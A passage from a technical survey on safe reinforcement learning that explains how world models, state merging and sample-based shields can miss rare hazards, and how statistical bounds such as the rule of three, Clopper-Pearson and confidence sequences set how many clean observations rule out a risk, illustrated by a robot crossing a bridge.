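Yan and colleagues used a world model as the judge while they trained a driving program further. The program started with a score of 88.1 on the same kind of scale. With a judge trained only on safe driving, the score fell to 85.3. When they added their edited failures to the judge's training data, the score rose to 89.1, a modest gain over the starting point. The drop is probably the more telling result, because it shows that an optimistic model can make a driving program worse.

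Work on robot arms shows the same pattern and gives evidence about which failures are worth collecting. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took successful demonstrations, altered the actions (for example, by releasing an object too early) and ran the altered versions to see which failed. On 484 held-out failures in simulation, a model trained further on the standard data predicted success 80% of the time. Adding the altered demonstrations to the training data reduced this to 38% on average over four runs. In the main run, false alarms on successful actions rose from 31% to 38%.

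They also compared equal numbers of failures from two sources. The model's average success score was 0.124 higher for good actions than for bad ones when the failures came from altered demonstrations, but only 0.014 higher when they came from a robot's own unsuccessful attempts. Their explanation is that a model trained on one action per situation can fit the data without learning what a different action would have done. Real logs almost inevitably have this problem, since each episode records only the action that someone took. A neural model may therefore learn little about the bridge from a few accidents in unrelated places.

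Some predictions miss a hazard for a reason other than scarce training data. Zhang and colleagues ran the same simulated traffic twice, with the car acting differently each time, and found that world models often left out a vehicle that had emerged from a side street in the first run. The models' input covered only the moments before the vehicle appeared, so it contained no information that the vehicle was coming. Adding crashes to the training data would not supply that information.

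### What learning from a fixed dataset assumes

Offline reinforcement learning computes a policy from a fixed dataset, without trying anything out in the environment. Its guarantees need an assumption about coverage, namely that the data contain enough uses of every action that the new policy might choose. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, give a version with explicit numbers. The best policy in the learned model is close to the best in the real environment, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if every state-action pair occurs at least

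$$\frac{8V^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}$$

times. Here $V$ is the largest possible total reward, $\zeta$ is the loss of reward that the engineer will tolerate, and $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how quickly later rewards lose weight. For a grid of 25 cells with four actions, $V=1$, $\zeta=0.1$, $\gamma=0.95$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula requires about eight million uses of every state-action pair. Galesloot and colleagues call such requirements "prohibitively large", and later work such as *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) tries to reduce them.

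Baseline bootstrapping, the method from Laroche and colleagues mentioned earlier, does not require the data to cover every action well. If an action's count in the data is below a threshold, the new policy takes it exactly as often as the old one did. The remaining probability goes to the well-covered action with the highest estimated value under the learned model. With high probability, the new policy then earns at least about as much reward as the old one.

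This keeps the agent from taking rarely logged actions more often than the old policy did, but the fallback is only as safe as the old policy. Suppose the old policy crossed the bridge on 30% of trips, the log covers 100 trips, and the threshold is 50. The 30 crossings are too few, so the new policy also crosses on 30% of trips and falls on 0.3% of trips. A looser variant lets the new policy take a poorly covered action less often than before, though Laroche and colleagues have no proof of improvement for it. It would not help here unless the log contained a fall, because without one the model rates the shorter route as better.

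Above the threshold, the method relies on the observed frequencies, so a missing fall can do more damage. If the old policy crossed on only 1% of trips, a log of 10,000 trips contains 100 crossings. If none of them ended in a fall, the new policy will cross on every trip, and the rate of falls per trip will rise from 0.0001 to 0.01. The old policy was fairly safe because it rarely used the bridge, which also gave its log a good chance of containing no falls.

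The guarantee also concerns total reward, which may not reflect safety. Galesloot and colleagues point out that baseline bootstrapping does not limit the probability of reaching an unsafe state, so they add a shield that uses ranges of probabilities to limit it.

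## How model fitting and state merging lose transitions that the data contain

Suppose the log records 1,000 crossings of the bridge, ten of which ended in a fall, so the observed frequency equals the true probability of 0.01. A shield that took its probabilities directly from these counts would block the bridge. But the shield may instead use a model built by fitting a neural network to the data or by merging states, and either step can lose the transition to a fall.

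### Predictions that average over outcomes

A common way to train a network to predict a number is to minimise the squared error between its predictions and the recorded values. Suppose the network predicts the robot's height above the water after a crossing. The far bank is at 5 metres and a fallen robot is at 0. If all crossings look the same at the start, the network has to give a single answer $c$ for all of them, with an average squared error of

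$$0.99\,(c-5)^2+0.01\,(c-0)^2.$$

This is smallest at $c=4.95$, the average of the recorded heights, although no crossing ends at 4.95 metres. If the shield counts any height below 1 metre as a fall, it classifies the predicted outcome as safe and calculates zero risk for the bridge. A million crossings with 10,000 falls would give the same prediction.

Averaging is harmless if the network predicts the right quantity. If 1% of outcomes are falls, a network trained to output 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise would predict 0.01, which is the risk. Averaging causes problems when the network averages the physical outcomes and someone then checks whether that average is safe.

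The main alternative is likelihood training, in which the network outputs a probability distribution and training raises the probability of the recorded outcomes. If the distribution lists "far bank" and "fallen" separately, the best fit again gives the fall a probability of 0.01. Giving a recorded fall probability zero would make the training loss infinite, so this method may underweight the fall but should not drop it. The fall can still be nearly lost, however, if the network can output only a normal distribution of heights, which has a single peak. The best fit then has a mean of 4.95 metres and a standard deviation of about 0.5, which gives a height below 1 metre a probability of about $10^{-15}$.

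*Frozen Flows Forget* (2026) describes a long-standing fault of models trained on pixels, which drift towards a blurry average of the possible next frames. In the bridge example, the average frame would show a robot on the far bank and a second robot in the water at 1% opacity.

### Small and brief events

Image losses usually add up the errors of all pixels, so an object's size affects how much the network learns about it. In a frame of 64 by 64 pixels, a ball that covers four pixels makes up about a thousandth of the image.

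*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined five world models of Pong, a video game in which players hit a ball back and forth. In the predicted games, the ball vanished, reversed direction for no reason or bounced wrongly off a paddle. The researchers then trained new players entirely inside each model and tested them in the real game, where scores range from −21 to 21. The new player trained in the DIAMOND model scored −9.6, compared with 19.7 for the original player. The one trained in STORM scored −21, compared with 18.7 for the original.

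They suspected that the ball supplied too little of the training signal, so they added a second loss, the average squared error over the ball's pixels alone. Averaging over these pixels removes the effect of the ball's size. With the same 100,000 recorded steps as training data, the extra loss raised the scores of four of the five models by 5.8 to 12.0 points. STORM did not improve, because its main fault was a poor response to the player's actions.

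The data were identical, so the gains suggest that the original objective left information in the log unused. But the gains are noisy. Each version had only three training runs, the researchers chose the weight of the extra loss using the same score they report, and the best average was still only −1.0. The ball also appears in most frames of the game, whereas a fall from the bridge would be both small and rare.

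*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* makes a similar correction by giving other road users extra weight in the loss, because background makes up most of a uniform squared loss. Without this weighting, road users in the predicted videos followed their prescribed paths less closely, and the difference was larger for pedestrians than for vehicles. Because the test prescribed the road users' motion, it doesn't show how much the weighting helped the model predict crashes without being given that motion.

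Rarity matters in likelihood training too. Suppose a network gives the fall a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.01. Its average loss per crossing rises by

$$0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.001}+0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.999}\approx 0.014.$$

In the earlier log with 50 crossings in a million steps, that is an increase of $7\times10^{-7}$ per step. If the network cannot fit everything, predicting the river's surface slightly better reduces the loss more than learning the right probability of a fall.

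Liu and Tang (2026), in *Events, Not Pixels*, measured what happens to brief events in 26 Atari games. They compared real and predicted runs of 60 steps that began from the same frames and used the same actions. A separate program used each pair of consecutive frames to detect whether the player had scored or the game had ended. Liu and Tang then replaced the predicted frames around those few events with the real ones. Across 44 combinations of model and data that passed their reliability checks, this removed a median of 70% of the error in the predicted total reward. Replacing the same number of random steps removed 17%.

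The errors were hard to spot by eye or by the usual measures. Pixel errors were no larger in frames around events than in other frames, and replacing the steps with the largest pixel errors removed only 15% of the error in reward. An engineer who judges a world model by its picture quality could easily miss that it omits the events that matter.

The clearest result came from Freeway, a game in which the player scores by crossing a busy road. A network trained on squared error reproduced 9% of the scoring events. Allowing for timing errors of up to eight steps raised this only to 15%, so most of the events were missing, not just late. A diffusion model trained on the same data reproduced 94%. This kind of model generates each frame by gradually removing noise and can produce a different outcome each time.

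When Liu and Tang trained the diffusion model's network on squared error, it reproduced 95% of the events. They credit the network for the improvement, so a better network was enough, even with squared error. This is likely because the earlier frames and the actions mostly determine what happens next in Freeway, which leaves only one outcome to average over. In the bridge example, however, the log does not determine the outcome, so even a perfect network trained on squared error would predict 4.95 metres.

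Most of the events in this experiment were points scored, not accidents, and game endings contributed very little to the error. Models can also predict events that don't happen. On Boxing, DIAMOND predicted a total reward of 6.67, while the true total was 2.31. Omissions were more common overall, and they made up an even larger share of the errors in *ScratchWorld* (2026), a benchmark in which explicit rules trigger the events. Models tested on it reported an event in 1.4% of cases, although half of the cases contained one, and ten of the twelve events they reported were real.

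### Codes that leave out the hazard

A world model can also lose the hazard when it compresses each image into a short code. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) explains that DreamerV3, a widely used world model, makes this code as small as it can while still reconstructing the training images adequately. A thin layer of ice on the bridge may change only a few pixels, so leaving it out may add little reconstruction error. If the code leaves out the ice, an icy bridge and a dry one have the same code, and the model makes the same prediction for both.

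A network can also fail to distinguish between actions. Xu and colleagues checked how well a robot world model's success scores separated actions that worked from actions that failed. On the tasks where the model predicted success for 80% of failures, a successful action scored higher than a failed one 49.5% of the time, about the same as chance. On another set of tasks, the scores separated the two just as poorly but were nearly all low, so the model predicted success for only 2.5% of failures and 1% of successes. A shield using these scores would allow most actions in the first set and block nearly all in the second, largely regardless of the action.

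Such predictions can look sharp and certain. In an example from Yang and colleagues' MiraBench, a robot tried to lift a milk carton and failed. The world model showed a clean grasp and a successful lift, with the carton intact, even though its instructions described a failed attempt.

### Too few imagined rollouts

A shield can permit an unsafe action even if the world model gives the fall its true probability of 0.01. Calculating the exact risk is impractical with a neural world model, so some shields estimate it by sampling. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) uses DreamerV3 to generate imagined rollouts in which the agent follows its current policy for some steps. The fraction of rollouts that stay safe is the estimated probability of safety. If this is too low, a backup policy takes over.

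If each rollout independently contains the fall with probability $p$, the chance that none of $m$ rollouts contains it is $(1-p)^m$. For $p=0.01$ and $m=50$, this is about 61%. When no rollout contains the fall, the estimated risk is zero.

This error changes from one visit to the next, unlike a gap in the log, because the shield generates new rollouts each time. The shield would block the bridge on 39% of visits and allow it on the rest. If the robot tries again later each time it is blocked, there is a 99% chance that the shield lets it cross within five visits.

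About 300 rollouts give a 95% chance of at least one fall. But as with the log of 300 crossings, a single fall leaves the estimate below the limit, so the shield would still allow the crossing about 20% of the time. If the program follows the most probable outcome at each step instead of sampling, its rollouts will never include a fall.

Goodall and Belardinelli give a formula for how many rollouts are sufficient. To get within $\eta$ of the true probability with confidence $1-\delta$, sampling from a perfect model needs

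$$m\ge\frac{1}{2\eta^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

For $\eta=0.005$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula requires about 74,000 rollouts from a perfect model. A learned model needs four times as many, and its error at each step must not exceed $\eta$ divided by the number of steps. The formula covers every probability, including 0.5, where random variation is greatest. If the true value is near 0.01, roughly 1,500 rollouts from a perfect model are enough. With only fifty rollouts, the formula guarantees an accuracy of just ±0.19.

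The same difficulty affects samples from the real system. In *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016) tried to verify some very improbable properties of a communication protocol. The recorded runs did not contain the events, so the learned models gave them a probability of zero. The researchers note that estimating the probability directly from simulated runs is also ineffective for such properties.

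### Merging a risky state with safe ones

The abstraction can hide a hazard without any neural network. In a variant of the bridge, suppose the log also records the temperature, in 20 bands of one degree. In the coldest band the bridge is icy and the robot falls on 10% of crossings. In the other 19 it never falls. An engineer then merges all 20 into a single near-bank state $z$. The merged state's transition probabilities are weighted averages,

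$$\hat T(z,a,s')=\sum_{s\in z}w(s)\,\hat T(s,a,s'),$$

where $w(s)$ is the share of the recorded uses of action $a$ that took place in the concrete state $s$. If the robot crossed equally often in every band, the merged risk of a fall is $0.10/20=0.005$.

This average is a twentieth of the risk on ice. A shield with a limit of 0.01 would allow crossing the bridge in all weather. The usual strict limit of 0.005 would just block it, but one more safe band would lower the average to 0.0048, and the shield would then allow crossing. More data would not help, because the average is already exact.

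As with the wind earlier, the result depends on how people used the robot while recording the log. If they were a tenth as likely to send it over an icy bridge as over a dry one, the icy band's share drops from 1/20 to 1/191, and the merged risk drops to about 0.0005.

An average is still the correct risk for a single crossing if the shield has no access to the temperature and the robot will meet the 20 bands as often as in the log. But it greatly understates the risk of repeated crossings on a cold day. The merged model doesn't carry the temperature from one crossing to the next, so it treats each crossing as an independent draw from the 20 bands. This gives a 4.9% risk over ten crossings, compared with a true risk of 65% if the bridge stays icy all day.

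The cautious alternative gives the merged state the highest risk of any state in it, here 0.10. The shield then blocks the bridge in all weather, although crossing would be safe in 19 of the 20 bands. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a related option that replaces probabilities in the abstraction with an adversary's choices to obtain worst-case guarantees. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues likewise prove that their shield is sound on a finite abstraction for any choices an adversary makes within the model. These methods still protect against a hazard only if it is in the model. If the estimated risk is zero in all 20 bands, the merged state's risk is also zero.

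Merging does help when the states really are alike, although it is hard to find out whether they are. Suppose the true risk is 0.01 in every band and the log has 50 crossings in each. Without merging, an average of 12 of the 20 bands contain no falls, and the shield wrongly allows the bridge in those. Merging gives one estimate from 1,000 crossings, which almost certainly include a fall. Using the highest of the 20 separate estimates would overstate the risk. In about 85% of such logs, at least one band has two or more falls, so the highest estimate is at least 0.04, four times the true risk.

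### Merging by statistical test

IOALERGIA is an algorithm that decides from the data which states to merge. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking*, introduced it, and Tappler and colleagues use it to learn the models for their shields. Its input is a set of traces, each of which records one run as alternating observations and actions. It works as follows:

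1. Build a tree in which each distinct beginning of a trace is a node. Label the node with its last observation, and record how many traces pass through each branch.
2. Starting near the root, compare each node with the states found so far. If it has the same label as one of them and their futures don't differ statistically, merge the two and add up their counts, including those of their successors. A node that matches no existing state becomes a new one.
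3. Divide the counts by their totals to get transition probabilities.

The second step uses the following test. Suppose an action was taken $n_1$ times at one node and $n_2$ times at the other, and led to a particular observation $f_1$ and $f_2$ times. The nodes pass if

$$\left|\frac{f_1}{n_1}-\frac{f_2}{n_2}\right|<\left(\sqrt{\frac1{n_1}}+\sqrt{\frac1{n_2}}\right)\sqrt{\tfrac12\ln\frac{2}{\alpha}}.$$

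To be merged, two nodes have to pass the test for every action and observation, and so do their successors. The parameter $\alpha$ limits the chance of wrongly separating two nodes that represent the same state, but nothing limits the chance of wrongly merging two nodes that represent different states, because the algorithm merges nodes unless there is evidence against it.

This test is very weak for rare outcomes. Suppose an icy node and a dry node have the same label and 700 crossings each, with 70 falls on the icy node and none on the dry one. At $\alpha=0.05$, the difference in fall frequency is 0.10 and the threshold is 0.103, so the algorithm merges the nodes into one state with a fall risk of 0.05. Yet if the dry node had a fall risk of 0.10, the chance of 700 crossings without a fall would be less than one in $10^{32}$.

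The threshold comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any probability and so allows for as much random variation as a fair coin has. Rare outcomes vary far less, but the test doesn't account for this. It needs about 74,000 crossings at each node to separate one with a 1% risk from a safe one.

In practice the program chooses $\alpha$ by searching for the model with the highest score, which is the log-likelihood of the data minus a penalty of $\tfrac12\ln N$ per parameter, where $N$ is the length of the data. In the largest slot-machine experiment that Mao and colleagues report, the search settled on values of $\alpha$ between 0.00006 and 0.004. At $\alpha=0.001$, the 74,000 crossings become 152,000.

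The score can favor a model that omits a rare hazard. With two actions, three possible observations and a million symbols of data, the penalty for an extra state is about 41 points. Separating the icy band from the 19 safe ones gains about 0.3 points per icy crossing, so it improves the score only after about 136 icy crossings, which would include around 14 falls. The search also assumes that the score has a single peak as $\alpha$ varies. Wang and colleagues tested an algorithm of the same family on standard benchmarks and found that the score often fluctuated, so the search may not find the best value.

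A large log can still contain few observations per node. Mao and colleagues' largest log had five million symbols but produced a tree with over 1.1 million nodes, an average of fewer than five symbols per node. The algorithm applies its test to the original tree, so evidence does not accumulate as nodes merge, and the test has almost no chance of detecting a rare difference at most nodes.

The algorithm nevertheless found the correct 1,727 states in that experiment, probably because it never merges nodes with different labels, and each label already included the symbols on all three reels and the number of spins so far. In a second version, the middle reel had two kinds of bar that looked identical but affected the other reels differently. With bars on the first two reels, the chance of getting a third could be as high as 0.30, depending on the kind of bar. In the learned models, it was between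 0.03 and 0.07, because runs with either kind of bar had the same labels and shared the same nodes from the start. The rare outcome here was a prize, but if it had been an accident, the models would have underestimated its risk by a factor of four to nine.

The choice of labels therefore determines much of what the algorithm can learn. Tappler and colleagues label an agent's position on a grid only by its terrain type and the directions of any adjacent pits. Two tiles with the same terrain and pits in the same directions get the same label, so the algorithm can distinguish them only if their recorded histories and futures differ enough.

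Merging states can also blur how probabilities change over time. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with a protocol in which computers elect a leader, the true probability of success jumped as the number of rounds increased. The learned model produced a smooth curve that was far off for three, four and five rounds.

Mao and colleagues argue that with unlimited data the algorithm recovers the true structure and probabilities. This requires that the labels determine the state and that every action keeps occurring in the data. The hidden bars violated the first condition, and a shield that blocks actions during data collection violates the second.

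### Actions with no data

After learning the model, an engineer has to choose a completion rule, which specifies what happens after actions that the log does not contain. Tappler and colleagues use the two rules described earlier. During training, an untried action leaves the agent where it is, and in the final shield it leads to an unsafe state. The table shows the resulting risk for a single bridge crossing, where the true risk is 0.01.

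| Log of the bridge | Risk under the training rule | Risk under the final rule |
|---|---|---|
| No crossings | 0 | 1 |
| 1 crossing, no fall | 0 | 0 |
| 100 crossings, no falls | 0 | 0 |
| 100 crossings, 1 fall | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The final rule sets the risk to 1, the maximum, until the first crossing. A single safe crossing then lowers it to 0, because the rule no longer applies.

Merging can stop the strict rule from applying even to an action that nobody tried in the state concerned. Suppose the robot crossed the dry bridge 100 times without falling and never crossed it when icy. The statistical test passes automatically if one of the counts is zero. If the dry and icy nodes agree in everything else, the algorithm merges them, and the merged state has 100 safe crossings. The completion rule applies only after merging, when there is no longer a gap to fill. The final shield then allows the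 robot to cross the icy bridge based on data from the dry one.

For shields that forbid all risk, merging tends to cause the opposite problem, since one recorded accident can block an action throughout the merged state. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, found that the standard merging algorithm for such shields often classed safe actions as unsafe early in training, when it had little data. They changed it to merge states only when they share a long enough stretch of behaviour. This is the reverse of IOALERGIA's default, and it should also reduce the risk that an action is treated as safe in one state because it was safe in another. But their shield allows actions that are missing from its data so that the agent can explore, which means it would permit the first crossing of the icy bridge.

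## How many observations rule out a hidden hazard

A safe bridge produces a log with no falls, but a dangerous bridge often does too. Each additional crossing without a fall makes it less plausible that the bridge is dangerous, and a short formula gives the number of crossings needed to rule out a hazard.

### The missed-event formula

Suppose an action causes harm with probability $p$ and the log contains $n$ independent uses of it. Each use ends without harm with probability $1-p$, so all of them do with probability $(1-p)^n$. To keep this at or below some accepted error chance $\delta$, the log needs

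$$(1-p)^n\le\delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For the bridge, with $p=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives 298.1, which rounds up to 299 crossings. A bridge with a 1% risk per crossing produces 299 clean crossings in a row slightly less than 5% of the time, and 100 in a row about 37% of the time.

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and $\ln 0.05$ is close to $-3$, so 95% confidence takes about $3/p$ clean trials. After $n$ clean trials, the upper limit on $p$ at 95% confidence is about $3/n$, which medical researchers call the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes using the rule for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials. If 3,000 patients took the drug without a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000.

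The result $3/n$ is an upper limit, not an estimate. After 100 clean crossings, it is 3%, three times the bridge's true risk. The same article warns that reporting this limit as a side effect's frequency can make rare effects look more common than they are.

The formula also assumes that the log records every fall. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study with no recorded harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If the robot's sensors register only 80% of falls, the recorded rate is 0.008 and the number of crossings needed rises from 299 to 373.

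$\delta$ is the chance of a clean log if the bridge is dangerous, which can be very different from the probability that the bridge is dangerous. Suppose 95% of all bridges have a 1% risk and the other 5% are perfectly safe. A dangerous bridge then has only about a 5% chance of 299 clean crossings, yet nearly half of the bridges with that record are dangerous. To calculate the probability that a particular bridge is dangerous, an engineer would have to know how common dangerous bridges are, which is usually unknown.

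### Many actions at once

A shield depends on many state-action pairs, and any of them can hide a hazard. If 1,000 pairs each have an unknown hazard that occurs in 1% of uses, and each pair has been recorded 299 times, about 50 of those hazards will be missing from the log.

The usual remedy is to divide the allowed error chance among the pairs. The probability of at least one error is no greater than the sum of the individual error probabilities, so 1,000 pairs with an error chance of 0.00005 each have a combined error chance of at most 0.05. With $\delta=0.00005$, the formula gives 986 uses per pair, or 986,000 in total.

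The number per pair grows only with the logarithm of the number of pairs, so a thousand times as many pairs require only 3.3 times as many observations of each. (If the pairs' observations are independent of each other, one can multiply probabilities instead of adding them. This reduces the 986 to 983.)

Getting 986 uses of every pair, including the rarely used ones, is harder. At the earlier log's rate of 50 crossings per million steps, 986 crossings would take about 20 million steps.

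### From a clean record to an upper bound

Ruling out a risk of 0.01 is not enough to permit the bridge, because the shield's limit is 0.005. The engineer needs an upper bound on $p$ that is below the limit. After $n$ clean crossings, the natural choice is the largest $p$ that would still give a clean log with probability $\delta$:

$$p_{\max}=1-\delta^{1/n}.$$

This is the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound for zero events. Statisticians call it exact because they calculate it directly from the probabilities of the possible counts. After 100 clean crossings, the bound is 2.95%, almost six times the 0.5% limit. It takes 598 clean crossings to bring the bound below the limit.

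Much of the software in this field instead uses Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a one-sided bound of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ when no events are observed. The merging test described earlier uses the same inequality, and in both cases it requires more observations than necessary when events are rare. The table compares the bounds at 95% confidence.

| Clean crossings | Exact upper bound | Rule of three | Hoeffding's upper bound |
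|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 39% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 12% |
| 299 | 0.997% | 1.003% | 7.1% |
| 598 | 0.4997% | 0.502% | 5.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.030% | 1.2% |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 0.005% | 0.4996% |

Hoeffding's inequality requires nearly 60,000 clean crossings to bound the hazard's probability below 0.005, a hundred times as many as the exact bound. The required number grows with $1/p^2$ for Hoeffding's inequality and with $1/p$ for the exact bound, so the ratio increases as the hazard gets rarer.

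Software that reports a two-sided interval usually assigns half the error probability to each end, which requires more data than necessary if only the upper end matters. With 100 clean crossings, the exact upper end is then 3.6% instead of 2.95%, and getting it below 0.5% takes 736 clean crossings.

Some intervals fail when the hazard never appears in the record. The Wald interval, the one in most textbooks, is the observed frequency $\hat p$ plus or minus a multiple of $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. When $\hat p$ is zero, the margin is also zero, so the interval contains only 0. An engineer who replaces the point estimate with a Wald interval still estimates the bridge's risk as zero. For the 1% bridge, this happens in the same 37% of logs.

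In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) classify the Wald interval as unsound, meaning that it excludes the true value more often than its stated error rate. They found that many tools for analysing probabilistic systems use unsound or wasteful methods, and they recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval.

*What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) recommends another common method, the Wilson score interval with continuity correction, alongside Clopper-Pearson. The paper by Budde and colleagues, which the same three researchers co-wrote, classes the Wilson interval as unsound because its coverage falls slightly short of the stated confidence level when that level is high and the probability is near 0 or 1. Rare hazards are in that range, so Clopper-Pearson is the safer choice for them.

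Even the exact bound blocks many bridges that are safe enough. A bridge with a risk of 0.001, a fifth of the limit, has only a 55% chance of 598 crossings without a fall. In the other 45% of cases, the team has to collect more data or give up on the bridge.

### Checking the bound more than once

Suppose the team records one fall in its first 598 crossings and decides to continue. With one fall, the exact bound drops below 0.005 at 947 total crossings, so the team permits the bridge if there have been no more falls by then.

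If the team chooses one check in advance, its chance of error is at most 5%. Trying the second check after the first fails raises that chance. For example, a bridge with a risk of exactly 0.005 should stay blocked, but it has a 5.0% chance of passing the first check and a 2.6% chance of failing the first and passing the second, so the team permits it 7.6% of the time. If the team recalculates the bound after every further crossing, with no limit on the number of crossings, it is certain to permit this bridge eventually.

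Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, prove that each of the usual intervals, if recalculated after every observation, is certain to exclude the true probability at some point, for some values of that probability. They found that the correctness proofs in six earlier works on learning MDPs from samples are flawed for this reason. However, they could not find a case where the existing programs reliably gave wrong answers, because those programs use Hoeffding's inequality, which is conservative enough to compensate.

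The remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct together with probability $1-\delta$, however often anyone looks. For one of Kueffner and colleagues' sequences and a clean record, the condition for ruling out a risk of $p$ becomes

$$(n+1)(1-p)^n<\delta.$$

The stricter condition requires 2,127 clean crossings for the limit of 0.005, compared with 598 for a single planned check. A team doesn't need the stricter condition if it will permit the bridge only when the first 598 crossings are all clean. It can look at the log every day, because it won't grant permission before the 598th crossing.

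### Why no clean record proves a fall impossible

All these bounds are above zero for every $n$. If the risk is one in a million per crossing, 10,000 crossings will all be clean 99% of the time, so we cannot use the log to tell that bridge from a perfectly safe one.

Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, turn this into an impossibility proof using a three-state system. From the start, the system goes either straight to a target or into a waiting state. In the waiting state, it moves to the target with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step and otherwise stays put. The system is certain to reach the target eventually if $\varepsilon$ is positive, but may wait forever if $\varepsilon$ is zero. Until someone sees the system move from the waiting state to the target, the observations fit both cases. If the system always starts by entering the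 waiting state, an observer therefore needs at least $\ln\delta/\ln(1-\varepsilon)$ observations, which grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero.

Knowing the number of states, the number of actions and the desired confidence is therefore not enough to calculate in advance how many samples are needed. Akshay and colleagues show that this limit applies to checking a proposed proof of correctness as well as to finding one. The rare transition in their example is desirable, but the same argument applies to a rare fall.

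The result concerns whether a fall ever happens, with no time limit. Over $h$ crossings, a fall probability of $p$ adds at most $hp$ to the risk. To keep the risk over 200 crossings to at most 5%, it is enough that $p$ is at most 0.00025, and showing this takes about 12,000 clean crossings. An upper bound on $p$ is therefore enough for a shield with a finite horizon and a positive risk limit. A shield that forbids all risk depends on whether a fall is possible at all, which no amount of clean data can settle without a further assumption.

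### Assuming a minimum probability

The standard assumption is that every transition that exists has at least a known minimum probability, $p_{\min}$. A fall is then either impossible or has a probability of at least $p_{\min}$. Setting $p=p_{\min}$ in the missed-event formula gives the number of clean crossings needed to rule out the fall altogether. This is 299 for $p_{\min}=0.01$, 2,995 for 0.001 and about three million for one in a million.

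Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a more general test. For each outcome observed for a state-action pair, they calculate a Clopper-Pearson lower bound on its probability. They treat the log as complete for that pair when these bounds add up to more than $1-p_{\min}$. An unseen outcome would have a probability of at least $p_{\min}$, leaving at most $1-p_{\min}$ for the observed ones, so a larger sum means that no outcome is missing, unless one of the bounds is wrong.

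(In *What Are the Odds?*, the printed condition has $p_{\min}$ in place of $1-p_{\min}$. This is presumably a slip, but it matters to anyone who copies it into code. With $p_{\min}=0.01$, a bridge would pass after a single safe crossing.)

The robot has reached the far bank on every bridge crossing so far, so we need only one lower bound, on the probability of reaching it. With a two-sided 95% interval, this bound is $0.025^{1/n}$ after $n$ crossings, which exceeds 0.99 after 368 clean crossings. A one-sided 95% bound needs only 299, because half of the two-sided interval's 5% error probability goes to the upper end.

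The test needs many more crossings if the action has several common outcomes. Suppose a crossing ends equally often on the left or the right side of the far landing. Each lower bound then has to be within 0.005 of one half, which takes nearly 39,000 crossings. A direct count needs fewer. At most 100 outcomes can have a probability of 0.01 or more, so the chance that any of them has not been observed after $n$ crossings is at most $100\times0.99^n$. This falls below 5% at 757 crossings, regardless of how many outcomes there are.

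The total error chance has to be divided here too. When the transition graph is unknown, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues divide it among all conceivable transitions, from every state and action to every state. A model with 250 states and four actions has 250,000 such transitions. With a total error chance of 0.05, a bridge in this model needs 1,604 clean crossings to pass the test, compared with 368 if the error chance were not divided.

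The number of observations needed also depends on whether the team can choose the starting state. Suppose a hazard lies behind three successive transitions, each with probability 0.01. A team that can start a simulator in any state needs 299 trials of each transition, or 897 in total. If every run must begin at the initial state, only one run in a million passes through all three, and the team needs about three million runs. Akshay and colleagues' general bound also grows exponentially with the number of steps, and they leave open whether a better method could avoid this. If the agent made only a few runs, a shield with a positive risk limit could permit a one-in-a-million risk of an accident, but a shield that forbids all risk could not.

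### When the hazard is rarer than assumed

If $p_{\min}$ is set higher than the true probability of a hazard, the test can wrongly declare the hazard impossible. For example, if the engineer assumes $p_{\min}=0.01$ but the true risk of a fall is 0.001 per crossing, there is a 69% chance of 368 crossings without a fall. The test would then rule out a fall, so its error rate is 69% rather than the stated maximum of 5%.

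Before the test, the exact 95% upper bound from those 368 crossings was about 0.8%. After the test, the graph no longer includes the fall, so its probability is zero and the upper bound has no effect. At a limit of 0.005, permitting a single crossing is still correct because the true risk is below the limit. But over 200 crossings the true risk is 18%, while the model's estimate is still zero.

The data that led to this error cannot reveal it, because a log with no falls would be expected whether the hazard is absent or merely rare. A later fall would reveal it. A program that treats the graph as settled must still be able to revise it after a fall, because the graph will have no transition that matches what the program just recorded.

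Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on where the lower limit comes from. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, consider it a relatively light assumption, because chemists typically know bounds on reaction rates, and the smallest probability in a system described in a modelling language can be read off the description. Kueffner and colleagues also quote the opposite view, that for things like error rates it is easier to list the possible transitions than to give a lower limit on their probabilities. The bridge seems closer to the second case, because a robot could clearly fall off, but there is no obvious reason why the chance of a fall, if it is not zero, should be at least one in a hundred.

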